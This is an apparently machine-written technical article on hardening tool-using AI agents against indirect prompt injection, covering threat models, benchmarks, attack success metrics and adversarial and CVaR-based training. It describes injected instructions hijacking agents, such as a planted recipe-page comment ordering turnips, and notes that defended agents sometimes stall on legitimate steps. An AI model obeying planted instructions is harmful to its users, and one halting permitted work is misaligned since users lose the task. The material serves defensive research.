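# Training tool-using AI agents to withstand worst-case prompt injection

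## Tool-using agents, injected instructions and adversarial training

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling external functions, such as a web search, an email client, a code interpreter or a payment service, and reads what they return before taking its next step. Developers deploy these agents as browsing, coding and office assistants, and much of the text the agents read comes from people whom neither the developer nor the user knows. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a file. An agent that reads them may carry out the attacker's task instead of its user's, or alongside it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the user types the hostile text. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

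One remedy is adversarial training, in which a developer generates attacks against the model, trains it to resist them, and usually repeats the cycle. But an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one that works, so an agent that resists the typical injection may still be easy to hijack.

### One episode, step by step

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to find a lentil soup recipe on a cooking site and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent has a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and two tools, one that opens a web page and one that adds items to the list.

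The model receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request, then generates a call to the page-opening tool. The software around the model runs that call and appends the page to the model's context. The page contains the recipe and a reader's comment telling any AI assistant to put twenty turnips on the list. The model generates its next action from everything in the context. The injection succeeds if the model adds turnips, whether or not it also adds the recipe's lentils, onions and stock. The episode continues, one action and one tool output at a time, until the model writes a final answer without calling a tool.

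*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the context at step $t$ as $H_t = (s, t_u, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1})$, which consists of the system prompt, the user task, and all previous actions and observations. The agent samples its next action from a probability distribution conditioned on $H_t$. One poisoned observation therefore remains in every later context in the episode, and the agent can act on the injected instruction several steps after opening the page.

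The comment and the recipe are both text. Language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. Developers label the parts of the context by role and train models to give the system prompt priority over the user and the user priority over tool outputs. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this ranking in *GPT-Red* as an instruction hierarchy. But the model itself has to apply the ranking, and it does so through learned behavior, which a well-chosen injection can override.

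Ignoring every instruction in a tool output would not work either. If the recipe says that the ingredients for the stock are on a second page, an agent that refuses to go there leaves the shopping list incomplete. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example in *RAISED*, in which a service asks for a confirmation code that it has just sent to the user's inbox. They found that agents trained to resist injections sometimes stopped at such a step. Refusal is enough against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, but an agent that halts when it meets an injection protects the user without completing the task.

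### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only part of a tool's output and cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights. In the soup example, the attacker controls the comment under the recipe, but not the shopping-list software or the user's message. Wallace and colleagues limit their attacker to a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. Dhouib and colleagues add the condition that the agent always has any tool the injection asks it to call, so that no attack fails merely because the action was impossible.

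Researchers agree much less about what the attacker knows. Dhouib and colleagues consider static attacks, whose text does not depend on the model under attack. The attacker in He and colleagues is adaptive. It knows which defence is in place, can query the deployed agent repeatedly, and can revise the injection after each failure. An agent's resistance to static attacks is weak evidence that it will resist adaptive ones, so the same success rate under these two assumptions is not the same result.

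### Counting hijacks and finished tasks

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked episodes in which the agent carries out the injected instructions. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report it both without an attack (benign utility) and with one (utility under attack).

Papers define utility under attack slightly differently. Debenedetti et al. count an attacked episode towards utility only if the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. He et al. require only that the agent complete the task. An agent that buys both the lentils and the turnips scores zero under the first definition and one under the second.

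ASR is easy to reduce if usefulness is ignored. An agent that stops calling tools never encounters an injection, and an agent too weak to carry out the attacker's task will fail at it. In their 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models were more likely to fail at the attacker's task. *CT0* (2026), a paper on language models for cybersecurity, reports results for two filters placed around the same agent. Without a filter, the attacker succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked episodes and the agent completed 23 of 32 benign tasks. The first filter reduced the attacker's successes to 4, but the agent completed only 13 benign tasks. The second reduced them to 2, and the agent completed 22. The filters had similar ASRs, but the agent completed ten fewer benign tasks with the first and only one fewer with the second.

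Two benchmarks from 2024 recur throughout the literature. One of them, AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has its own user tasks and attacker goals, which are paired to create security cases. The first version had 629 of these cases from 97 user tasks, and later work, such as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), counts over 900. The agent chooses its own tool calls, and ordinary program code then checks the state of the environment to determine whether, for example, money was transferred or an email was sent. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

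*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler benchmark that combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions aim at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and 32 at stealing private data and sending it away. Each case begins after the first tool call, with the poisoned output already in the context, and tests what the agent does next. In data-theft cases, a model simulates the stolen data and the agent gets one more step. Some models produced unusable outputs, so the main measure, ASR-valid, excludes them. GPT-4 with a simple reasoning prompt followed the injection in 24% of cases, though this figure is now of historical interest.

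Both benchmarks use much shorter tasks than agents handle today. *AgentDyn* (2026) puts the average AgentDojo task at three steps and describes InjecAgent as a single-step test. AgentDojo's stock attacks have also become less effective. In *AutoDojo* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent frontier model, stayed below 10% ASR on the static attack with no defence. Adapted attacks, however, still got through a filter that had completely stopped the static one. A low ASR on the stock attacks may therefore mean little more than that the attacks are old.

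### Defences outside the model

A developer can protect an agent without changing the model. Permission systems restrict which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Isolation sets the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Filters scan tool outputs for injections. *Kairos* (2026) presents a system that enforces security at the boundary between the agent and its tools, and tests it on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. The undefended agent had an ASR of 47.0% and a benign utility of 82.7%. An injection detector cut ASR to 9.5% but also cut benign utility to 40.1%. The boundary system reached 2.7% and 85.1%. Although the paper is reporting on its own system, these results are good enough to raise the question of why a developer should also train the model. One reason is that such systems work best when the attacker's action differs visibly from the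 user's. A permission rule can stop an agent from emailing strangers, but it has more difficulty blocking an injected instruction to add turnips to the list, because the user did authorise the agent to add vegetables. Telling the two apart requires understanding the request. The methods that follow change the model's weights and can be combined with any of these outer defences.

### Training as a game between two players

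Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form. Let $\theta$ stand for the agent's weights, $x$ for a scenario (a user task, an attacker's goal and a place where the injection goes), and $S$ for the set of injections that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ is high when the agent does badly. The developer then wants to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{d \in S} L(\theta, x, d)\right].$$

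In the inner maximization, the attacker searches for the injection $d$ that maximizes this agent's loss in this scenario. In the outer minimization, the defender adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small on average over scenarios. Ordinary training on a fixed collection of attacks replaces the maximum with an average over the collection. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over the worst fraction of cases, lies between that average and the maximum.

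The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to its pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes an early version in which half the training loss came from clean images and half from altered ones, with the alterations continually recomputed against the current network. On handwritten digits this cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) applied the min-max formula to this setting, taking it from an older tradition of robust optimisation. They insisted on stating the set $S$ first, because a small worst-case loss then guarantees that no attack within the set succeeds, though it guarantees nothing about attacks outside it. Against their strongest attacks, their digit classifier kept an accuracy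 of over 89%, and their classifier for small colour photographs kept 46%.

The guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, which is much harder for text than for images. For images, $S$ is a small region around the original picture, and an attacker can raise the loss by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from up to 100,000 random points per image and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggested that gradient methods would not find much stronger attacks. An injection is a string of words, so it has no small region around it to search, and gradients cannot pass through the tool calls between the injection and the outcome. Developers therefore approximate the maximum with hand-written templates, automated search, or a second language model that they train to write injections. Wallace and colleagues, at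 OpenAI, trained such an attacker and its defenders against each other. With any of these methods, the strongest injection found gives only a lower bound on how strong an injection can be.

The loss $L$ must penalize both hijacks and failure to complete the user's task. If it counted only hijacks, an agent that does nothing would minimize it.

### Reinforcement learning for the two players

The attacker and the defender can each learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs, receives scores and shifts towards what scored well. Lambert (2025) defines the main terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, seen as a distribution over possible outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt, which for a chatbot is a single answer to a prompt and for an agent is a whole episode, including its tool calls. The reward $r$ is a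 number assigned to the rollout. An attacker might get 1 when the agent obeys the injection and 0 otherwise, while a defender might get 1 for finishing the user's task and ignoring the injection.

A raw reward is hard to interpret, since a reward of 1 means little in a scenario where every attempt earns 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, deals with this by comparison. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and each rollout gets the advantage

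$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so when the agent ends up following an injected instruction, the harmless step of opening the page is penalized as much as the step of following the instruction.

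Suppose eight rollouts start from the same poisoned recipe page. Seven produce the right shopping list and get a reward of 1, and one adds turnips and gets 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the seven good rollouts each get an advantage of about +0.38 and the failed one gets about −2.65. If four of the eight had failed, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A lone failure therefore has a larger effect on the update than each of several failures would. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

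Some of that push comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which, as Lambert notes, gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts agree. Some researchers drop the division to remove this bias. The lone hijack would then count −0.875 and each of four hijacks −0.5, a much smaller gap. But dropping the division also weakens the signal from groups in which one rollout differs from the rest, so a developer who cares about rare hijacks may prefer to keep it.

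The full GRPO objective adds two restraints:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move the policy much further in the direction a single batch favours. The last term is the KL penalty, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, typically the model before training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$ with 64 rollouts per question. Other papers that use GRPO omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026)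 on mathematical reasoning with tools.

The penalty appeals to defenders because the reference model can already make shopping lists, and an agent that stays close to it should keep that skill. But the reference model also follows the injected instruction to buy turnips, so training with $\beta$ too high preserves that weakness as well.

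## Choosing a worst-case measure

Before training an agent, a developer has to decide which number the training should lower. The min-max formula uses the loss under the strongest possible injection, which nobody can compute. In practice, the developer has a finite list of attacks with a success rate for each. The developer can reduce that list to one number in several ways, and the choice can change which of two agents ranks as more robust.

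### Ten injections, two agents

Suppose an attacker has written ten comments for the recipe page, all asking for turnips, and a developer runs each one many times against two agents. Five of the comments never succeed against agent A, two succeed 5% of the time, and the other three succeed 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. Every comment succeeds 10% of the time against agent B.

Both agents have a mean ASR of 0.10, which is the correct success rate for an attacker who picks a comment at random and posts it once. The median is 0.025 for A and 0.10 for B, so a developer who chose by the median would deploy A, even though one of the ten comments hijacks it half the time.

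The maximum over attacks is 0.50 for A and 0.10 for B. This measure suits an attacker who tries all ten comments on a copy of the agent and then posts the best one. Because it depends on a single attack, it is easy to misjudge from limited data. If the developer runs each comment only 20 times against agent B, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds four or more times, which makes the measured maximum at least twice the true value of 0.10. Rerunning the top attack on fresh episodes corrects this overestimate.

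A developer can also group the attacks by attack type, tool or task, and take the highest group average. Suppose A's five zeros are blunt commands and the other five comments pose as part of the recipe. The group averages are then 0 and 0.20, which shows the developer what kind of comment to worry about. But if the developer groups the comments by length, and the 0.50 comment is grouped with four of the zeros, both groups average 0.10 and A looks the same as B. How much the highest group average tells the developer therefore depends on the groups, which have to be defined in advance.

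Some groupings reveal large differences in ASR. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and varied how many tool calls the agent made before it reached the injection. The ASR was 60% at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and zero at the fourth and fifth. The pooled figure of 18% doesn't show this spread. However, each depth had only 20 trials, so the 95% interval for the first call runs from 39% to 78%. The agent's normal sequence of calls also seems to have ended at the third, so the zeros may partly reflect injections that it never read.

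Grouping attacks by the attacker's goal is also useful because hijacks differ in how much harm they do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with five goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% across the five, with rates for individual goals well above and well below that. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and very damaging. That hijack and the harmless email count equally toward an ASR unless the developer separates them or weights them by harm.

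### The average over the worst fraction

CVaR averages the loss over the worst cases only, and the tail fraction α sets how large a share of the cases that is. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of ten attacks is two attacks, so CVaR is (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40 for agent A and 0.10 for agent B. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for any random cost $Z$ as

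$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \min_{w}\left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^{+}\big]\right\},$$

where $(Z-w)^{+}$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $w$, or zero if it does not. For agent A the minimum occurs at $w = 0.30$, among other values. Only the strongest comment exceeds that threshold, by 0.20, which comes to 0.02 when averaged over all ten. Dividing by α gives 0.10, and adding the threshold gives 0.40 again.

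CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the maximum as α approaches zero. With ten equally likely attacks, it reaches the maximum at α = 0.1, where the tail is a single attack. If the tail is not a whole number of attacks, the last one counts in part. At α = 0.25 the tail is two and a half attacks, so the third-worst counts half, and agent A's CVaR is (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.05)/2.5 = 0.34.

CVaR also equals the worst average result that an adversary can cause if it can change how often each attack occurs but cannot multiply any attack's probability by more than 1/α. In the example, each comment starts with probability 0.1, and at α = 0.2 the adversary can raise that to at most 0.5. Its best choice is to split all the probability between the two strongest comments, which succeeds 40% of the time. The attacker that CVaR describes therefore knows roughly which attacks work best but cannot use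 only the best one. Chow and colleagues extended this result to sequences of decisions, where the adversary changes the probabilities at every step. The limit of 1/α then applies to the product of the factors by which it multiplies probabilities along the whole path, so it cannot do its worst at every step.

The developer has to define what counts as a case. In the example, the cases are attacks, each with its own success rate. If they were single episodes, each either a hijack or not, 10% of episodes would be hijacks for both agents. Half of the worst 20% of episodes would then be hijacks, so CVaR would be 0.50 for both. With yes-or-no outcomes, CVaR is the ASR divided by α, up to a ceiling of 1, so it adds no information beyond the mean. It becomes useful when the cases differ by degree, either because they are attacks with different success rates or because some hijacks do more harm than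 others.

### What a good average can conceal

Research on safe reinforcement learning, where the agents are mostly simulated robots, has more measurements of this problem than research on prompt injection does. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a robot that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes average 100. They also evaluated policies from five standard training algorithms. On one navigation task, an algorithm kept its mean cost to 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Across all three navigation tasks, no reported policy kept the average of its worst 10% within the budget.

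An average over attackers can mislead in the same way. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies controllers for simulated walking, hopping and running robots, with attackers that slightly falsify what the robot senses. The controllers are small neural networks, and the study involves no language models. To compare five agents, the researchers trained 432 attackers, each with a different combination of training settings, and recorded each agent's return (its total reward) against every attacker.

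Agent 5 never had a catastrophically low return. Agent 1 did under some of the attackers, but it did well enough against the rest to rank first by both mean and median return. A developer using either measure would have picked an agent that some attackers could reliably cause to fail catastrophically. Andam and colleagues recommend the minimum return or CVaR instead. Prompt injections may not produce the same spread of outcomes, but a mean or median can still favor an agent with many strengths and a few severe weaknesses, as the median does with agent A.

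The choice of α can determine which method scores better on CVaR. On the walking task, the researchers' own training method beat an older one when α was 0.02 or less, but lost to it when α was larger and the average included more of the moderately strong attackers. In the worst case, their method had a return of 2,155, against 401 for the older one. A developer should therefore choose α before seeing the results.

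### What repetition does

All these figures describe a single attempt, but an attacker who can post one comment can usually post twenty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out the arithmetic for jailbreaks. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

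$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

An injection that works 10% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 20 attempts with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.88. The implications for the two agents depend on how the attacker uses the attempts.

| The attacker's attempts | Agent A hijacked at least once | Agent B hijacked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One comment, picked at random | 0.10 | 0.10 |
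| Each of the ten comments once | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 20 attempts, with a new random pick each time | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 attempts with the strongest comment | over 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 20 attempts with one comment, picked at random at the start | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Agent A looks much safer than agent B only in the last row. Half of the time, the attacker has picked a comment that never works against agent A, so repeating it does not help. Any comment eventually works against agent B if the attacker keeps repeating it.

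ASR@k on a benchmark behaves like that last row, with scenarios in place of comments. It takes the maximum over attempts within each scenario and then the mean across scenarios. If two agents have the same ASR on one attempt, the one whose failures are concentrated in a few scenarios will have the lower ASR@k. CAISI's results fit this pattern, with the average success rate rising from 57% to 80% when its staff repeated each of the five attacks 25 times. If every attack had succeeded 57% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, so some of the five must have stayed hard to carry out throughout the 25 attempts.

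For the same reason, the order of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. A method that makes random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival on one attempt and better within 15. They also found a way to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. If the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then for large budgets

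$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx (1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts tested, $N$ is the larger number of interest, and $a$ comes from the fitted curve. A small $a$ means that many requests almost never succeed, so the total rises slowly. For example, if 60% of scenarios fall within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, about 84% should fall within 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

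The formulas assume that attempts on the same scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed. When this assumption fails, repeated attempts can be less or more effective than the formulas predict. An agent that always chooses its most probable next token responds to the same page in nearly the same way each time, so a second identical attempt adds little. A service that blocks an account after a failed attack also makes later attempts less likely to work. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts makes later ones more likely to work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of attacking agents that see how each attempt scored and share notes. Later injections build on earlier ones, so the success rate of the first attempt is a poor guide to that of the hundredth.

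ASR@k also counts a scenario as lost if an injection works once, even if it would fail the next time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter count for jailbreaks, in which an attack succeeds only if all $k$ attempts do. With three attempts, the strongest comment against agent A would meet this standard with probability 0.125, compared with 0.001 for any single comment against agent B. The stricter count is more relevant for an attacker who gets only one chance at the real victim and needs a reliable injection.

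### Worst within what?

A "worst-case" ASR is the highest ASR among a given set of attacks, so it depends on which attacks are included, as well as the attacker's query budget and level of access to the agent. In CAISI's tests, the strongest of AgentDojo's stock attacks had a success rate of 11%. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks tailored to the same model, developing them on some user tasks and testing them on others. The strongest of these had a success rate of 81%.

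Evaluators cannot simply reuse one agent's attack set for the next. Andam and colleagues listed the strongest 5% of their 432 attackers against each of six defences and found little overlap between the lists. A set assembled against an older agent may therefore miss the new agent's weakest points, in which case the maximum over that set will underestimate the worst case.

The query budget can matter as much. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one defended model had an ASR of 2.2% on AgentDojo's static attack and 78.8% against an attacker with 800 attempts per scenario. Kurakin and colleagues found that all the models they tested became less resistant as the attacking model improved.

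Comparisons that ignore such differences can be worthless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a jailbreak paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. At a success rate of just 1% per attempt, 392 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. That requires researchers to state what counts as success, which attacker goals they sampled, what the attacker could do, and how they combined attempts into one result.

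A usable statement about an agent might be that its ASR@100 was 12% over 80 named scenarios, against an attacker who knew the defence and saw the agent's tool calls after every failure but could not read its weights. Without these conditions, the 12% could reflect either a very secure agent or an attacker who made very little effort.

Repetition also magnifies mistakes in scoring. Suppose an agent never obeys an injection, but the judge wrongly reports a hijack in 1% of episodes. If those errors are independent, the measured ASR@100 will be about 63%. Any measure based on the maximum has this problem, so the developer should check the attacks scored as successful by hand or with a second judge.

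### Which number to lower

The mean is the easiest measure to estimate, but unequal improvements can lower it by the same amount. Cutting the success rate of agent A's worst comment from 50% to 40% lowers the mean by one percentage point, and so does reducing the success rate of both 5% comments to zero. Only the first change would affect a patient attacker.

When used as a training target, the maximum puts all the weight on the 0.50 comment and none on the 0.30 comment until the 0.50 comment has fallen below it. A single scoring error can then direct training at an attack that does not work. CVaR at α = 0.2 counts both comments and is less sensitive to an error in either, so it is the more practical target for training. The maximum and the ASR@k remain better for judging the finished agent against a patient attacker. The worst-group measure is worth adding when the developer already knows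 that one tool, such as payments, can do far more damage than the rest.

The developer still has to choose α. Andam and colleagues advise a small value where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against ordinary attacks also matters. An agent that moves money calls for a smaller α than one that keeps a shopping list. But a smaller α leaves less data to average. With 1,000 attacks, CVaR averages over 100 at α = 0.1 but only ten at α = 0.01, where it is nearly as fragile as the maximum.

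## Training on the worst attacks with conditional value at risk

Training an agent to lower CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, is more complicated than training it to lower an ordinary average, because the worst cases change as the agent improves. For example, a comment that hijacks the shopping agent half the time is among the worst cases at first, but may no longer be after an hour of training.

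### From a tail average to a gradient

With $C$ for the cost of a case and $\eta$ for the threshold that separates the tail from the rest, the training problem is to minimize the CVaR formula over the agent's weights $\theta$ as well:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[(C-\eta)^{+}\big]\right\}.$$

Since both steps are minimizations, a developer can alternate between them or do them together. With the weights fixed, the slope of the expression in $\eta$ is $1-P(C>\eta)/\alpha$, which is zero when $C$ exceeds $\eta$ in exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases. The best threshold is therefore the value of $C$ at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases begins. With the threshold fixed, standard reinforcement learning can lower the remaining term, which is an ordinary average of the amount by which $C$ exceeds the threshold in each case.

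In the dual form, an adversary chooses weights $q$ for the cases, none of them above 1/α times a case's normal share. For $N$ equally likely cases, this gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i C_i \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i} q_i=1,\;\; 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha N}.$$

If αN is a whole number, the maximizing weights are equal on the worst αN cases and zero on the others. CVaR training is therefore a milder version of the min-max game in which the adversary cannot write new attacks.

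To get a gradient, the developer needs to know how the weights affect the cost. They do so only through the probabilities of the agent's actions, so a rollout's influence on the gradient is its excess cost times the gradient of its log-probability. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the standard estimator for returns. For costs it becomes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,C_i\ge\hat\eta}(C_i-\hat\eta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

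where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th rollout and $\hat\eta$ is the cost at the edge of the tail in the current batch. A step against $\hat g$ makes the costly rollouts less likely.

Suppose the cost is the number of unwanted turnips on the shopping list, and ten episodes end with 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 9 and 20. At α = 0.3, the tail consists of the last three episodes, which average 11 turnips. The threshold is 4, so the episode with 20 turnips gets a weight of 16/3 (about 5.3) in the update, and the one with 9 gets 5/3 (about 1.7). The episode with 4 turnips gets a weight of zero, and the seven episodes outside the tail don't affect the update.

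This has two drawbacks. The first is that the update discards 70% of the rollouts at α = 0.3 and 95% at α = 0.05, even though each rollout takes many model calls and tool calls. The second is what Luo and Delage, following earlier work, call blindness to success. The agent added no turnips in five of the ten episodes, but the update doesn't directly make those episodes more likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes the bad episodes less likely, other episodes become more likely. Those may be episodes with correct shopping lists, or episodes in which the agent refuses to open the page.

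### When every failure costs the same

Luo and Delage also point out that the gradient vanishes if all the cases in the tail are equally bad, because each is then exactly at the threshold. This is a special case in robotics but the usual one in injection training, where the program that checks an episode typically reports only whether the agent was hijacked.

Let $C$ be 1 for a hijacked episode and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of a hijack. For a threshold between 0 and 1, a hijack exceeds it by $1-\eta$ and a resisted attack does not exceed it, so the expression to minimize is

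$$\eta+\frac{p(1-\eta)}{\alpha}=\frac{p}{\alpha}+\eta\left(1-\frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

This is a straight line in $\eta$, so its minimum lies at one end. If $p$ is below α, the line slopes upward, the best threshold is 0 and the value is $p/\alpha$. If $p$ is above α, the line slopes downward, the best threshold is 1 and the value is 1. Thresholds outside this range give higher values. Therefore

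$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min\left(\frac{p}{\alpha},\,1\right).$$

When the attack success rate (ASR) is below α, the gradient of CVaR is the gradient of the ASR multiplied by 1/α, so training on CVaR is the same as training on the ASR with a higher learning rate. When the ASR is above α, which is when the agent most needs training, the gradient is zero. With α = 0.1, CVaR doesn't change when the ASR falls from 40% to 20%, because the worst tenth of episodes are all hijacks in both cases.

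Applying CVaR separately within each scenario makes this worse. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) defines its objective this way for chat models, taking the worst fraction of responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Its rewards are real numbers, so ties are rare. But if a developer used this objective on the ten comments that attack agent A, with yes-or-no costs and α = 0.2, training would ignore the two comments most likely to hijack the agent. Those comments succeed 30% and 50% of the time, so both would have a CVaR of 1 and a gradient of zero. The whole training signal would come from the comments that succeed 5% or 10% of the time.

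Graded verdicts, which assign different costs to different hijacks, are one way out. The other is to stop treating the episode as the case.

### Ranking attacks by their success rates

If the cases are attacks, the cost of each is its success rate. Let $p_j(\theta)$ be the probability that attack $j$ hijacks the agent. For $M$ attacks, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(p_j(\theta)-\eta\big)^{+}\right\},$$

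and its gradient is the average of $\nabla p_j$ over the attacks in the tail. For agent A at α = 0.2, that means the average over the 50% comment and the 30% comment. The gradient does not vanish when success rates exceed α, because α now sets how many attacks belong to the tail and has nothing to do with how often they succeed.

The developer estimates each $\nabla p_j$ by running the attack $n$ times and comparing the rollouts with one another:

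$$\nabla p_j\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(C_{ji}-\bar C_j\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_{ji}),$$

where $\bar C_j$ is the share of the $n$ rollouts that ended in a hijack. If the strongest comment hijacks agent A in four rollouts out of eight, each hijack gets a weight of +0.5 and each resisted attempt gets −0.5. A step against the gradient then makes the resisted attempts more likely. This removes much of the blindness to success, because the agent learns from the occasions on which it withstood a strong attack. It does not remove the waste. With 1,000 attacks, eight rollouts each and α = 0.1, only 800 of the 8,000 rollouts enter the update, and the other 7,200 serve only to rank the attacks.

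The comparison within a group is the same as in GRPO, so a developer can keep an existing GRPO setup and drop the groups outside the tail. Inside the tail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives more weight to an attack that succeeds once in eight tries than to one that succeeds four times. A developer who wants the true CVaR gradient should therefore leave out that division.

Second, attacks that nearly always work often contribute nothing to the update, because all eight rollouts in a group end in a hijack. An attack with a true success rate of 90% produces such a group 43% of the time. The developer can compare these rollouts with a baseline from outside the group, such as the average over all attacks, so that training still makes hijacks less likely.

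The ranking also goes out of date. Once training lowers the success rate of the 50% comment to 8%, the 10% comment replaces it in the tail. If the agent later forgets what it learned about the first comment, the developer will notice only by testing the whole list again. If the attacks come from a trained attacker, the tail may consist mostly of variants of a single trick, and averaging over them is then little better than taking the maximum.

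### Attacks that only look strong

Selecting attacks by their measured success rates also selects for luck. Suppose there are many attacks, each with a true success rate of 10%, so the CVaR is 10% at any α. If the developer tries each attack eight times, the number of hijacks per attack follows a binomial distribution.

| Hijacks in 8 tries | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% |
| 1 | 38.3% |
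| 2 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 4 or more | 0.5% |

The worst tenth by this count includes every attack with three or more hijacks (3.8% of the total) and enough attacks with two to make up the other 6.2%. These attacks average 2.44 hijacks in eight tries, so they appear to succeed about 30% of the time, and the measured CVaR is three times the true one. A smaller α increases the error, with the worst hundredth appearing to succeed 44% of the time. More rollouts reduce it slowly. With 32 tries per attack instead of eight, the worst tenth still appears to succeed 20% of the time.

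This can make useless training look effective. If the developer trains for a round and then runs the selected attacks again, their success rate will fall from 30% to about 10% even if the training did nothing.

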